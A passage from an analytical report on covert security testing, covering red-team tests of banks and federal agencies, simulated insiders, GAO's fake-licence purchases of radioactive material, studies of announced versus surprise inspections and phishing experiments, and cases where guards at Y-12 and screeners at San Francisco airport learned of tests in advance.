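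The other danger is that a simulated attack causes actual damage. The Commission lists system crashes, interrupted services and lost or exposed data among the risks. It also notes that the defenders may cause damage themselves, for instance by interrupting a critical service while responding to the simulated attack.

The control team must assess these risks, including any threat to financial stability, before the attack and keep reviewing them. The testers need insurance that covers their negligence, and they must remove their malware and back doors at the end. The ECB tells banks to check that they can restore each system in scope from backups before any work on it begins. Much of the reason for testing covertly is to see how staff respond, including when they are tired or trying to help a colleague. Testing on a copy of the bank's systems would avoid most of the risk, but it would not show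 this because nobody works on the copy.

### What the regulators have published

Under the EU rules, the findings go to the authorities, and there is no provision for publishing them. Few results would exist in any case, because the Commission's standards took effect in July 2025. A bank that received its notice then and kept to the timetable above would have finished in about September 2026.

Britain publishes more. Its latest annual review draws on 13 CBEST assessments. The testers got in or moved around because firms had:

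- left systems unpatched or set up inconsistently
- allowed weak passwords, or let staff keep them in spreadsheets and open folders
- given accounts more access than they needed
- failed to separate important parts of the network, including development systems from live ones
- tuned their alarms badly, so that they missed the early stages of an attack
- run helpdesks that hardly checked who was calling

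An examiner with access to the settings could have found the unpatched systems and the undivided networks more cheaply. The helpdesks are a stronger argument for covert testing, because staff may not check a caller's identity even when a written procedure requires it. The most common scenarios involved compromised suppliers, deception of staff and malicious insiders.

The firms also rated their own ability to gather and use intelligence about threats, and their scores beat their targets in every area. These scores are compatible with the testers' findings, since a firm can know a great deal about the threats it faces and still keep passwords in a spreadsheet. But they suggest that relying on such self-assessments would give a regulator a more favorable view of firms' security than the tests did.

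The review counts 469 successful "tactics", an average of 36 per assessment, but not failed attempts, so outsiders cannot work out how often the defences held. It also does not give a pass rate or the number of firms whose defenders noticed the attack.

The regulators have some reason to withhold results. A raw count of captured flags would mislead if the testers had help, and detailed accounts of a few cases could help a criminal. They could still publish how many of the 13 firms detected the testers before the testers reached a flag, without naming the firms. The American nuclear regulator has published comparable totals for years while keeping the details secret.

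The best public clue to progress is the list of weaknesses that the tests find, which changes little. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) reported that the findings "again" showed the need for basic precautions, and two years later the regulators still described some of the gaps as foundational. This repetition suggests that annual warnings to the whole industry have not been enough to get the basics fixed. It doesn't show that any one bank ignored its results, because the sample of firms may differ from year to year.

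## Tests that simulate an insider

An insider is somebody who misuses legitimate access. For example, an engineer who wants to sell customer records can log in with her own password and open files that she also needs for her job. A test that simulates an insider therefore has to show whether anybody notices the misuse, whereas testers at airports and banks usually have to get past a barrier.

Records of past incidents can't show how many insiders go undetected. *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), a handbook from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, draws on more than 3,000 insider incidents, including thefts of trade secrets, sabotage, fraud and espionage. The collection includes only cases in which a court found the insider guilty or liable, so it leaves out everyone who got away with it. In a test, the overseer knows about every attempt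 and can count the ones nobody noticed.

### Why misuse is harder to test than entry

Suppose 1,000 employees each open sensitive files 20 times a day, and monitoring software wrongly flags one opening in every 1,000. The security staff get 20 false alarms a day, or about 5,000 in a working year. If one employee steals files that year and triggers an alarm, an analyst who has rightly dismissed all the others will probably dismiss hers too. The analyst also can't block every employee who opens a file, the way a guard at a gate can turn away anyone without a pass.

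A tester has to blend into this ordinary activity as a thief would, which is difficult with a new account. Gardner and colleagues advise organisations to establish a baseline of normal behaviour for their staff so that unusual activity stands out. An account created last week has no baseline, and software may treat it more strictly or more leniently than a long-serving employee's account. Borrowing a real employee's account would be more realistic, but the employee would have to know about the test.

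A tester who tries a locked door learns at once whether it opens, but an auditor may not discover a simulated insider's misuse of access until reading the logs weeks later. The overseer therefore has to decide in advance how long to wait before counting an attempt as missed, and should record how long each discovery took.

### Four ways to play the insider

| What the tester does | What it measures | What it leaves out |
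|---|---|---|
| Starts from an ordinary employee's account and sees how far it leads | Whether staff have more access than they need, and whether anyone notices them exploring | Insiders with special privileges |
| Asks a colleague to approve something he should refuse | Whether people apply a rule that software can't enforce, and whether they report the request | Requests from a friend of many years |
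| Moves marked dummy data out of the organisation | Whether software blocks the transfer, and whether an analyst responds | How a thief would get hold of the real data |
| Applies for access under a false identity | Whether the people who grant access check the applicant | What the applicant does with the access |

A test that combines several of these is more realistic, but a failure is harder to trace to its cause. If a tester persuades a colleague to approve a transfer and then moves the file out, the lack of an alarm might mean that the software is broken or that it correctly ignored an approved transfer.

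When a tester asks colleagues for an approval, the overseer should score reports separately from refusals, because reporting affects a thief's chance of success. Suppose a thief asks a company's 50 approvers one at a time until one agrees or reports her. If each has a 1% chance of agreeing and a 50% chance of reporting her, she succeeds about 2% of the time. If the chance of reporting is only 5%, she succeeds about 16% of the time. Each approver has a 99% chance of refusing in both cases, so an overseer who counts only refusals would give both companies the same score.

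Malicious insiders were among the most common scenarios in the latest British bank tests, but the regulators didn't publish how often anybody noticed them. The best public figures come from American government tests. Each of those tests covers part of what an insider could do, though none was designed to imitate employees.

### Dummy data at the Interior Department

The US Department of the Interior keeps personal information about federal employees in a cloud system. It relies on data loss prevention software to inspect outgoing traffic, block sensitive data and alert an analyst. *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data* (2024), by the department's Office of Inspector General, describes a week of attempts to get data past the software.

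The testers worked from a machine inside the system, using an account without special privileges, and installed no extra tools. This gave them about the same starting point as an ordinary employee with access to the system. They generated fictitious records that followed the same rules as real ones, because software could correctly ignore obviously fake data, and moved them in batches of 100, 1,000 or 10,000.

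The testers made more than 100 attempts. The software blocked none, and no analyst recognised any as malicious. More than 30 million fictitious records, over a gigabyte in all, left the system. The testers watched the department's logs and incident reports throughout. The rules allowed the department to end the test at any time by cutting off the testers' machine, but it never did.

The testers meant their final attempt to raise the alarm. They stopped using methods thieves use to avoid notice and moved a gigabyte of data, but still got no response. This rules out the explanation that they were too skilful for a reasonable defence.

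If the attempts had been independent, 100 misses in a row would put the detection rate below about 3%. But they were all made against the same software in the same week, so they are closer to a single finding that the software couldn't recognise this kind of theft. This is a design weakness, and the inspector general recommended adding rule-based checks of the data. An examiner who knew what to look for might have found the gap in the software's settings. The department could also have found it with the regular tests of these controls that federal standards require, but it had never run them in the years the system had been in the cloud.

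One control did work. The testers imitated an infected computer by making dozens of attempts to contact servers that criminals are known to use, and the government's filters blocked every attempt. Such filters help against malicious software, but they wouldn't stop an employee from sending files to an address not listed as dangerous.

The department gave the testers a copy of the system, with the same controls, so that they wouldn't disrupt anyone's work. A copy is good enough for testing software but worse for testing analysts, because no employees were using it, so there was no ordinary work to mask the testers' transfers. Somebody at the department also had to know about the test to supply the copy. Both facts should have made detection easier, so the real system may be no better protected than the result suggests.

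### Five months inside a federal agency

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks, ran its test on a live system. Federal law lets CISA look for threats and weaknesses in other agencies' systems without their permission, and with or without notice. In 2023 it used this power on a large civilian agency for about eight months, and published an account in July 2024.

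The team imitated a hostile state. It got in through a server that the agency had failed to update and, separately, by phishing an employee. From then on it used working accounts, as an insider would. In a shared folder it found a former employee's file of passwords for several powerful accounts, which a curious employee could probably have found too. Nobody had changed two of those passwords in more than eight years.

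The team then took control of the agency's whole Windows network and from there reached the systems of other organisations that the agency's network trusted. CISA notes that ordinary assessments rarely cover such connections, partly because of legal agreements and because each organisation owns only its own side. An overseer with authority over both sides can test the connections.

Once it had met its first objectives, the team began to imitate less skilled attackers to attract attention. After five months, CISA told the agency's security operations centre, which watches for attacks, about the test. The centre had not asked CISA whether any suspicious activity was part of a test, and it did not appear to be investigating.

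During the months when CISA describes its team as undetected, the tested agency's software did catch and isolate several of the team's tools, including the one in the first deceptive email. The security staff didn't always read the resulting alerts in their daily work. System administrators in another part of the agency also noticed odd behaviour and investigated it for weeks, but the security centre didn't know. The team saw the administrators investigating and moved its tools elsewhere.

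These are failures of operation, and they would be hard to find in a paper audit. An auditor could have confirmed that the agency had bought the software, that it worked and produced alerts, and that capable people were watching the servers. The covert test revealed that nobody was connecting the alerts with those people.

CISA also found that the defenders were used to catching their own organisation's red teams, which relied on particular methods. A team using different tools got past almost all of their detection rules. Like the fish vendors in Chile, the defenders had adapted to a familiar test, so an overseer should vary the testers and methods here too.

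After getting in through the outdated server, the team promptly told a few "trusted agents" at the agency, because a real attacker could have used the same vulnerability. This was the responsible choice, even though it gave the defenders a clue. The agency took more than two weeks to install the patch and didn't investigate the affected servers thoroughly enough to find the team, as it should have.

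CISA spent the last three months of the test working with the defenders. It withheld a list of its tools and servers so that they would learn to detect them by their behaviour. CISA reports that response times improved. The tested agency also removed more than 30% of its service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people.

In other assessments the organisation asks for the test. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a red-team attack on a critical infrastructure operator that had requested it. Organisations that volunteer probably care more about security than those that don't, so an overseer who tests only volunteers may overestimate how secure the rest are.

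### Licences for companies that didn't exist

Some insiders get their access by lying about who they are. GAO has tested a similar deception three times by inventing companies and trying to buy radioactive material that terrorists could use in a dirty bomb, which scatters the material with conventional explosives. Buyers need a license from the NRC or a state acting in its place. GAO's investigators were outsiders, but deciding whether a license applicant is genuine is much the same job as checking a new recruit.

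The International Atomic Energy Agency ranks radioactive material from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. Category 3 material can cause permanent injury.

| Published | What GAO set up | What it obtained | What stopped it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Two companies that existed only on paper | A real licence, and offers from two suppliers that together reached category 3 | State examiners planned a visit to the second company |
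| 2016 | Three companies with empty rented premises | One real licence, and commitments that together reached category 2 | Visits by officials to the other two |
| 2022 | Shell companies with forged licences | Category 3 material from two American sellers | A foreign seller checked the licence |

According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007), the NRC's examiner telephoned the company about corrections to its application but never visited, and GAO received the licence about four weeks after applying. The NRC's guidance listed 12 checks, such as an internet search for the company, but examiners could skip them if they saw nothing suspicious. GAO's investigators then altered the licence to remove its quantity limit, and one supplier offered them twice as many machines as they had asked for.

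GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes the next test, in which the investigators did nothing to make their rented space look like a business. Officials who visited two of the sites did not grant a licence. At the third site, the official accepted the investigators' assurances and the company got one. Counting the visit planned in 2007, visits stopped three of the four companies. This is weak evidence that visits would stop a terrorist, who could furnish the space to look like a business. The one failure is more informative, because an official visited an empty building and still approved the applicant.

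The 2022 test exploited a different gap, which GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) explains. Sellers of category 3 material can accept a copy of the buyer's licence without asking the regulator whether it is genuine. By the NRC's account, GAO set up five companies in four states, gave them websites, and made their licences from images found on the internet. A visit would have exposed the companies because GAO rented no premises, but it never applied to a regulator. GAO paid for two shipments and refused them on delivery, so the material never left the control of the shipper or the seller.

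A foreign seller telephoned the state regulator, although American rules didn't require this and the seller stood to lose the sale. The regulator alerted the FBI, which contacted GAO, and GAO dropped the purchase. GAO had wanted to find out whether customs officers would check the licence at the border, but gave up on that test, partly because some sellers wouldn't use the shipper it had vetted for safety.

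The NRC suspended its licensing programme after the 2007 test until it could decide what to correct, and in 2019 it updated its guidance to require visits to all unknown applicants. It has been slower to make sellers verify licences. The commissioners split 2–2 on a proposed rule, which had failed by March 2024. The NRC had meanwhile reminded licence holders of the existing requirements. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter dated 25 June 2026, still called for security features that would make licences harder to forge.

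The two agencies accept that the purchases succeeded but disagree about how much harm the material could do. The NRC counts immediate deaths and injuries from radiation, which category 3 material is unlikely to cause. GAO also counts evacuation and cleanup, and cites an accident at the University of Washington that cost $156 million and involved less than a category 3 amount. GAO has the better argument if the rules are meant to prevent economic damage as well as casualties. But a covert test can't settle what the rules are for, so an overseer should get agreement in advance on which failures would require a fix.

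### Trust, entrapment and privacy

The *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) describes work against insiders as "a dynamic effort requiring constant evaluation". It comes from the US National Insider Threat Task Force, which an executive order created in 2011 to help agencies that handle classified information build programmes against insiders. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Programs* (2022), a paper from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an association of American intelligence professionals, adds that such programmes have no "magic metrics" and that the right measures depend on the organisation. Covert tests fit this advice if the overseer uses them to check particular controls and doesn't rank organisations by a single score.

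Testing colleagues can also damage the trust that a workplace relies on. Gardner and colleagues include positive incentives among their 22 recommended practices and report that insiders misbehave less where employees feel supported by the organisation. This is a correlation, and well-run organisations may have both happier staff and less misbehaviour. But if support does reduce misbehaviour, a testing programme that staff resent could make it more likely.

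The consequences of a test depend heavily on what the tester asks people to do. If an employee approves a request without reading it, more training is a fair response to the carelessness. But accepting a bribe from a tester shows that an employee would commit a crime, and his employer can hardly keep him on, even though he may never have faced such an offer otherwise. Lawyers call it entrapment when officials induce somebody to commit a crime he wouldn't otherwise have committed, and staff may see an employer's fake bribe the same way even where the law doesn't.

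As a rough example, suppose 2% of a company's 500 engineers would accept a bribe, and a real thief approaches one engineer every two years. Over ten years, thieves would approach about five engineers, and the chance that at least one would accept is about 10%. Testing everyone would expose about ten people, so the company would dismiss ten people to remove a 10% chance of a theft over that period.

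The calculation understates the benefit if thieves are good at picking out people who will say yes, or if the tests deter others. For a secret whose theft would be catastrophic, the exchange might be worth it. For most organisations it probably isn't. The European rules for banks forbid testers to bribe staff. Asking staff to break procedure instead is less realistic, but it tests the control that the company relies on.

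Privacy is easier to protect. CISA's team came across personal information while searching live systems for passwords, but the Interior Department's testers avoided exposing anyone's information by removing records they had made up. Gardner and colleagues also discuss how European data-protection law applies to programmes that monitor staff. Testing such monitoring creates further records, including the names of colleagues who failed. An overseer who only wants to know whether the control works can report results by team, without names.

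### Senior insiders and accomplices

None of these tests gave the tester a senior person's authority. CISA's team gained an administrator's technical powers, so its test shows what a rogue administrator could have reached. But a stolen login doesn't give the tester a director's influence over her staff, and a junior engineer who would refuse an odd request from a stranger may find it much harder to refuse his boss.

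Simulating an insider who is a director is awkward because senior managers normally know about the test, as they do at the banks. An overseer with a legal power like CISA's doesn't need their permission, but would still need a real director to play the part, since the staff know what their director looks like.

The tests also didn't cover several insiders working together. In 2007 one GAO investigator posed as the company's president and another as its radiation safety officer, but both were outsiders. Collusion matters most for a two-person rule, because two dishonest employees can get the file without breaking the rule, so it is more useful to test whether they would be caught. An overseer could place two testers in the company, have them approve each other's requests for a few months, and see whether anybody notices the pattern.

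Even that would not reproduce the trust an insider builds over time. CISA told the security centre about its team after five months, while a real insider may have worked honestly for ten years before she steals anything. By then, her colleagues may not think to question a request they would question from a newcomer.

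## Studies comparing announced, unannounced and covert checks

Security agencies publish too little to show how much a warning changes the result of a test. Airport screeners did worse when the TSA's contractor tested them than when local testers did, and nuclear plants that strengthened their defences before a mock attack lost to the attackers less often, but neither comparison isolates the effect of a warning. Economists and doctors have better data on the same problem, because satellites record air pollution and hospitals record deaths whether or not an inspector is there.

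### Pollution on the days nobody measures

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the amount of soot, dust and other fine particles in the air, and counties that exceed the limit face costly penalties. By a 1993 estimate, a monitoring site costs $41,000 a year if it measures every day and $21,000 if it measures every sixth day, so the EPA lets many sites measure every sixth day. At the end of each year it publishes the next year's measuring dates.

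Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning to check pollution on the five days in every six without monitoring. His data covered 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends.

The monitoring calendar is the likely cause, because hardly anything else in the air follows a six-day cycle. Zou found no gap between measuring days and other days around sites that measured daily. He also found none around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants, most of which followed the same six-day calendar but were not used to enforce a legal limit. Where a six-day monitor was shut down, the gap disappeared because the air got dirtier on the former measuring days. People had therefore been cutting pollution briefly for the measurement,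 and pollution on the other days was at its normal level.

The gap averaged 1.6%, but it was more than 7% when the county's reading for the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and there was none when pollution was far below the limit. Local governments probably contributed, since they were 10% more likely on measuring days to issue a public warning asking residents to drive less and save energy.

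The same pattern is likely in security testing. Organisations that expect to fail an announced test have much more reason to prepare than those confident of passing. Advance notice would then improve the weakest sites' results most, so a ranking based on announced tests would understate how far they are behind the best sites.

An overseer who can't keep the dates secret could test more often instead. At sites that measured every third day, the gap between monitored and unmonitored days was under 0.3% and not statistically significant. The EPA tends to use more frequent schedules in dirtier places, where there is more reason to cheat, which makes the small gap more impressive. But frequent testing may not solve the problem, since Zou still found a significant response at three-day sites far from any daily monitor.

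Frequent or secret checks don't help much if the people under inspection can turn off the instrument. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) examined whether local governments skip air quality measurements when they expect high pollution, by testing whether monitors shut down at the same times as the government issues pollution alerts. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters of suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. An overseer who relies on a company's own logs should therefore seek an explanation for any gap, especially one from a period when the company expected trouble.

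### Surprise visits by inspectors everyone can see

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has made its inspections unannounced since 2006. But staff know about an inspection once it starts, and AcademyHealth, an association of health researchers, notes that hospitals now often train them in "survey readiness". The inspections last a week and come every 18 to 36 months.

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. It used records of 1.7 million admissions at 1,984 hospitals, all covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. In inspection weeks 7.03% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks. After adjustment for differences between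 the patients, the fall was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. At major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points.

The effect is small, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.01 to 0.22 points, only just excludes zero. When the researchers randomly shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, the real fall in deaths was larger than 99.5% of the resulting changes. Deaths are a crude measure of staff effort, because most patients who die would do so whoever was watching, so behaviour may have changed much more than the death rate did.

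Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Infections and the other safety measures in the study did not change significantly. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article, that the researchers suggested doctors and nurses were generally more vigilant. The change didn't last, since the death rate went back up after the inspectors left.

This study is the best of these for judging what covertness adds to surprise, although its evidence is indirect because the researchers did not compare open visits with covert ones. The hospitals had no warning of the date, and patients still did better while the inspectors were in the building. An organisation therefore performs somewhat better during an unannounced visit by identifiable inspectors than it does in an ordinary week, and only a test that staff don't recognise can remove the difference.

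The effect of notice on its own is less clear. Critics of announced hospital inspections in Denmark complained that the inspections created an "arranged reality", according to the published plan for a trial, *Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys* (2015). Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues reported the results in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (2017). They randomly assigned 12 public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones, and found no difference in how well the two groups met the standards.

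A trial with 23 hospitals could easily miss a modest difference. The hospitals had also volunteered, and the same programme had accredited all of Denmark's public hospitals since 2010, so they may already have known the standards well. The Danish result and Zou's are compatible if notice matters mainly where people expect to fail and can quickly make a temporary change. A county can ask drivers to stay at home on a monitoring day, but a hospital that lacks a system for tracking infections may not be able to build one in a few weeks.

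Hospitals can make some changes quickly. Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, list tactics from earlier research, such as putting the most compliant staff on shift, befriending inspectors and steering them away from problem areas. Since July 2023 Australia has required inspections at short notice, for example 48 hours. Scanlan and colleagues describe the evidence for this approach as scarce. Their study will follow two Queensland hospitals before and after their first such inspection, but it has no comparison group, so it is unlikely to show whether short notice works.

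The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a better chance of doing so. For years it inspected American drug factories without warning but gave foreign ones notice. FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022) says the agency gave notice abroad because transport in remote areas was unreliable and inspectors needed escorts in restricted economic zones. *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that Congress had directed the agency to try surprise inspections in India and then China. Citeline's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue* described the plan as a controlled comparison of announced and unannounced visits.

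The Indian phase began in March 2022, and the FDA had evaluated it by April 2023, according to GAO, which had pressed the agency to design the pilot so that it could judge the results. On 6 May 2025 the FDA said it would expand surprise inspections to foreign plants generally. In its release, *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025), the agency argued mainly from fairness, saying that foreign companies had "enjoyed a double standard". Fairness is a good reason to treat factories alike whether or not surprise inspections find more violations, so the new policy is weak evidence that they do.

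### Fake phishing emails

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or file or giving away a password. Many employers covertly test their staff with fake ones, which are cheap enough for researchers to use in large randomised experiments.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month study at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. The company sent eight simulated phishing emails, at random times, to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. The employees knew that the company sometimes ran such exercises, but not that researchers were studying them.

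The employees clicked on 5.7% of the emails, and 32% of them clicked at least once. An attacker often needs only one click. At a rate of 5.7%, somebody who emails 100 employees has a 99.7% chance of fooling at least one.

The experiment also compared ways of lowering the rate. Employees who saw no warning above the email clicked on about 10% of the emails. Those who saw a short standard warning clicked on fewer than 4%, and a longer warning that listed the suspicious features worked about as well. Half of the participants saw a training page whenever they fell for an email. This group clicked 3,593 times over the whole experiment, compared with 3,087 for the untrained half. Lain and colleagues suggest that the training may have given people a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them.

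Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a similar experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. Over eight months of tests, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than that of an untrained group. One reason for the small effect is that few employees read the material, with more than half of the training sessions ending within ten seconds.

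Training of this kind had little effect in either experiment, doing slight harm in one and slight good in the other. If a covert testing programme sends people who fail for more training, the overseer can't assume that the training works. It may work better for airport screeners, who have to complete it before they return to the task, than for office workers, who can close a web page. Overseers can find out by retesting the same people and comparing them with a group that didn't get the training.

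Both experiments compared trained people with untrained people who received the same fake phishing emails, so neither can show whether the tests themselves made anyone more careful. Ho and colleagues describe a smaller, later study by Lain's group in which people who received only an email warning of consequences for failing again did as well as people who received training. That fits the earlier argument that expecting a test deters carelessness.

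The San Diego results also show how much a failure rate depends on the test:

| Subject of the fake email | Recipients | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 4,931 | 1.8% |
| Benefits enrolment | 14,691 | 7.6% |
| Building evacuation | 17,359 | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 17,676 | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 4,954 | 27.7% |
| Holiday policy | 17,923 | 30.8% |

A security manager who sent the dress-code email in January and the password email in June could report that failures had fallen from 28% to 2%, even if nobody had learned anything. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by sending the emails to different groups in different orders and leaving one group untrained throughout. An overseer who wants to compare this year's covert tests with last year's needs to repeat some scenarios, even though staff may come to recognise them.

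Failures were also spread widely among the staff. About 10% failed in the first month, but 56% had failed at least once by the eighth. On average, 13% of recipients fell for each email, so if everyone had been equally likely to click on each of the eight emails, about two-thirds would have failed at least once. The actual figure is lower because some people clicked repeatedly, but it is close enough to show that failures weren't confined to a few careless people. A single covert test is therefore a poor way to choose individuals for retraining or punishment.

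Lain and colleagues also found that staff flagged about 9% of the fake emails, using a button the company gave them for reporting suspicious ones. The first reports arrived within minutes, which would have let the company block the email for everyone else. Such reporting is a strong defence against an email sent to thousands of people, but a much weaker one against a thief who asks one colleague to approve a copy of the model weights, because nobody else sees the request.

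### Why people miss what they rarely see

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rarely there. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects in pictures resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

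Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that the volunteers could still tell tools from other objects as well as before, but had become less willing to say that a tool was there. Detection can therefore improve without better eyesight or equipment, though false alarms also increase. Short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback made people more willing to report a tool, and the effect lasted when targets became rare again.

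In 2013 Wolfe's group repeated the experiment with 125 newly trained TSA officers, who searched simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. The officers also missed more threats when threats were rare, and did better after a burst of frequent ones. The group didn't test them later at a checkpoint, so the experiment doesn't show how long the improvement lasts at work.

Airports use threat image projection so that X-ray operators see threats more often. The software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then displays a message that the threat was fake. Each picture is a small covert test, so an airport can run far more tests than it could with undercover passengers. But the technique tests only the person looking at the screen, so it can't show whether a colleague would find the gun when searching the bag. Operators may also learn to recognise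 repeated pictures.

Frequent testing distorts the behaviour it measures. An operator who sees a fake gun every hour detects guns at the rate of someone who expects one every hour. This rate fairly estimates how well she would detect a real gun only while the fake ones keep coming, and only if the real gun looks like them. If the airport stopped projecting fake guns, she would probably get worse, and the old figure would be too high. The distortion is useful as long as the testing is permanent, because the extra vigilance also protects against real attacks.

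If frequent tests make people more alert, that is a problem for an overseer who tests heavily for a month and then leaves, or who wants to know how a company performs without the tests. The overseer could measure this effect by testing some people more often than others. Suppose 200 people at a company approve access to sensitive files, and each handles 200 requests a month. The overseer could make one request in 100 a test for half of them, chosen at random, and one in 1,000 for the rest. After six months the second group would have faced 120 tests, enough to estimate its detection rate to within about nine percentage points. If the first group caught a much larger share of its tests, the frequent tests were keeping people alert. With only ten approvers in each group, the rarely tested group would have faced 12 tests, too few to tell a detection rate of 50% from one of 75%.

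## Tests that leaked, caused harm or led to arrests

Investigators and reporters have reconstructed six episodes in which a security test went wrong, five in the United States and one in Slovakia. These cases show that certain kinds of failure are possible and how they happen, but not how often tests fail. There are too few of them, and they aren't a fair sample, because leaks that nobody notices go unreported.

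### The guards who won every battle

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes and dismantles nuclear weapons parts and stores enriched uranium for the US Department of Energy (DOE). In 2003 its guards worked for a contractor, Wackenhut Services. On 26 June that year the site staged a mock attack with four scenarios. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them. The guards won all four, which made the site's federal manager suspicious.

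The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirmed his suspicion. The day before the test, somebody had let two of the guards taking part watch simulations of all four scenarios. Both men denied that this had affected their actions, but when investigators watched the simulations, they saw that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. After the first scenario, word of the order of the remaining targets also spread among the lower ranks. The inspector general concluded that the results were unreliable.

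The manager caught the leak because he could compare the result with a prediction. If the simulations had given the guards a 10% chance in each of the two scenarios they were expected to lose, the guards would have won both by luck only 1% of the time. The simulations could also have been too pessimistic, but the leak prevented the test from showing whether they were. Y-12's live tests cost between $50,000 and $85,000 each.

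The investigators then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar leaks going back to the mid-1980s, including before tests run by reviewers from DOE headquarters. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would go for, what the target was, and whether to expect a diversion. They also said that guards had parked trucks to use as cover and followed the mock attackers on their tour of the site, and that managers had swapped in their best-prepared people. Some guards had reportedly disabled their laser sensors by removing the batteries or smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline.

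The evidence for all of this is testimony, because the investigators found no documents that supported or refuted it. Two Wackenhut employees named by witnesses denied passing on secrets. They said training focused on the site's weakest points, which the tests also attacked, so a guard could mistake ordinary training for a tip-off. That might explain some of the training, but not the disabled sensors or a claim that guards once learned the exact number of attackers about three weeks in advance. The DOE Office of Inspector General found the witnesses credible.

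Wackenhut helped plan the tests its own guards took, and the DOE set the company's fee by evaluating its performance. The inspector general recommended that the department reconsider this dual role and add "firewalls" between planners and guards. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the DOE's weapons sites, agreed. Wackenhut had already adopted a useful rule after learning that extra guards had been standing by for tests. It recorded where every guard was at a given moment and started the exercise from those positions.

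### The exam in the patrol car

Nine years later, guards at Y-12 got hold of another test in advance. After intruders broke into the complex on 28 July 2012, the DOE sent inspectors to examine its security. They planned mock exercises and a written test of the guards' knowledge. At about 11 pm on 29 August, an inspector riding in a guard supervisor's patrol vehicle found a copy of the test, with the answers. A sample of guards was due to take it the next day.

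The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traced how a security test leaked at Y-12. The inspectors had emailed the encrypted test to "trusted agents", people with permission to see test material in advance. They asked whether the questions suited Y-12. The federal security official who received it thought commenting wasn't his job. The company that operated Y-12 forwarded it to a manager at the guard contractor, now called WSI, who was not a trusted agent. He forwarded it to two officers, and one returned comments as requested.

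By the next day people had stopped treating the document as a test. The officer who had commented announced at the daily supervisors' meeting that he had revised "job knowledge questions", then emailed them to the shift captains so they could prepare their guards. His email told them not to leave the questions lying around or let a guard have them "in hand during an audit". The captains passed the questions to lieutenants, one of whom made copies for the guards.

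WSI's staff all testified that they hadn't meant to cheat. The investigators had no direct evidence against them but doubted their testimony, partly because the document was clearly headed as a test. WSI later fired the officer who had sent the email, after receiving two versions of it, one without the phrase about audits. He told investigators that he had considered deleting the phrase, decided against it, and then printed the altered version by mistake.

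The agencies also disagreed about the cause. The NNSA blamed a contractor official for abusing the trusted-agent arrangement. The inspector general thought the problem went beyond one official, because federal officials knew too little about guarding the site to check the questions, so the inspectors had to ask the company they were testing. His case is stronger, since a senior official of the operating company said he had handled inspection material the same way at another high-security site.

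The inspection office rewrote the test and began using email that recipients couldn't forward. At least once, it checked test material with the site in person instead of emailing it. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reported that WSI lost its contract at Y-12. The July break-in is probably a large part of the reason, though.

### Cameras that followed the testers

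San Francisco International Airport was among the airports that tried out private screeners after 2001. Its contractor, Covenant Aviation Security, worked under local TSA managers. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006), between August 2003 and May 2004 staff in the airport's control room followed undercover testers with surveillance cameras and on foot, and sent the testers' descriptions and locations to the checkpoints.

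The practice grew out of concern about security breaches. In February 2003 a breach forced the airport to evacuate its largest terminal, which disrupted more than 40 flights and cost an estimated $800,000. Later that month television journalists ran unauthorised tests. The TSA's deputy director at the airport then had the control room warn checkpoint supervisors whenever covert testing began, and managers wanted the cameras on testers so that they could contain a breach quickly. But the people who could follow testers from camera to camera also had an interest in the test going well.

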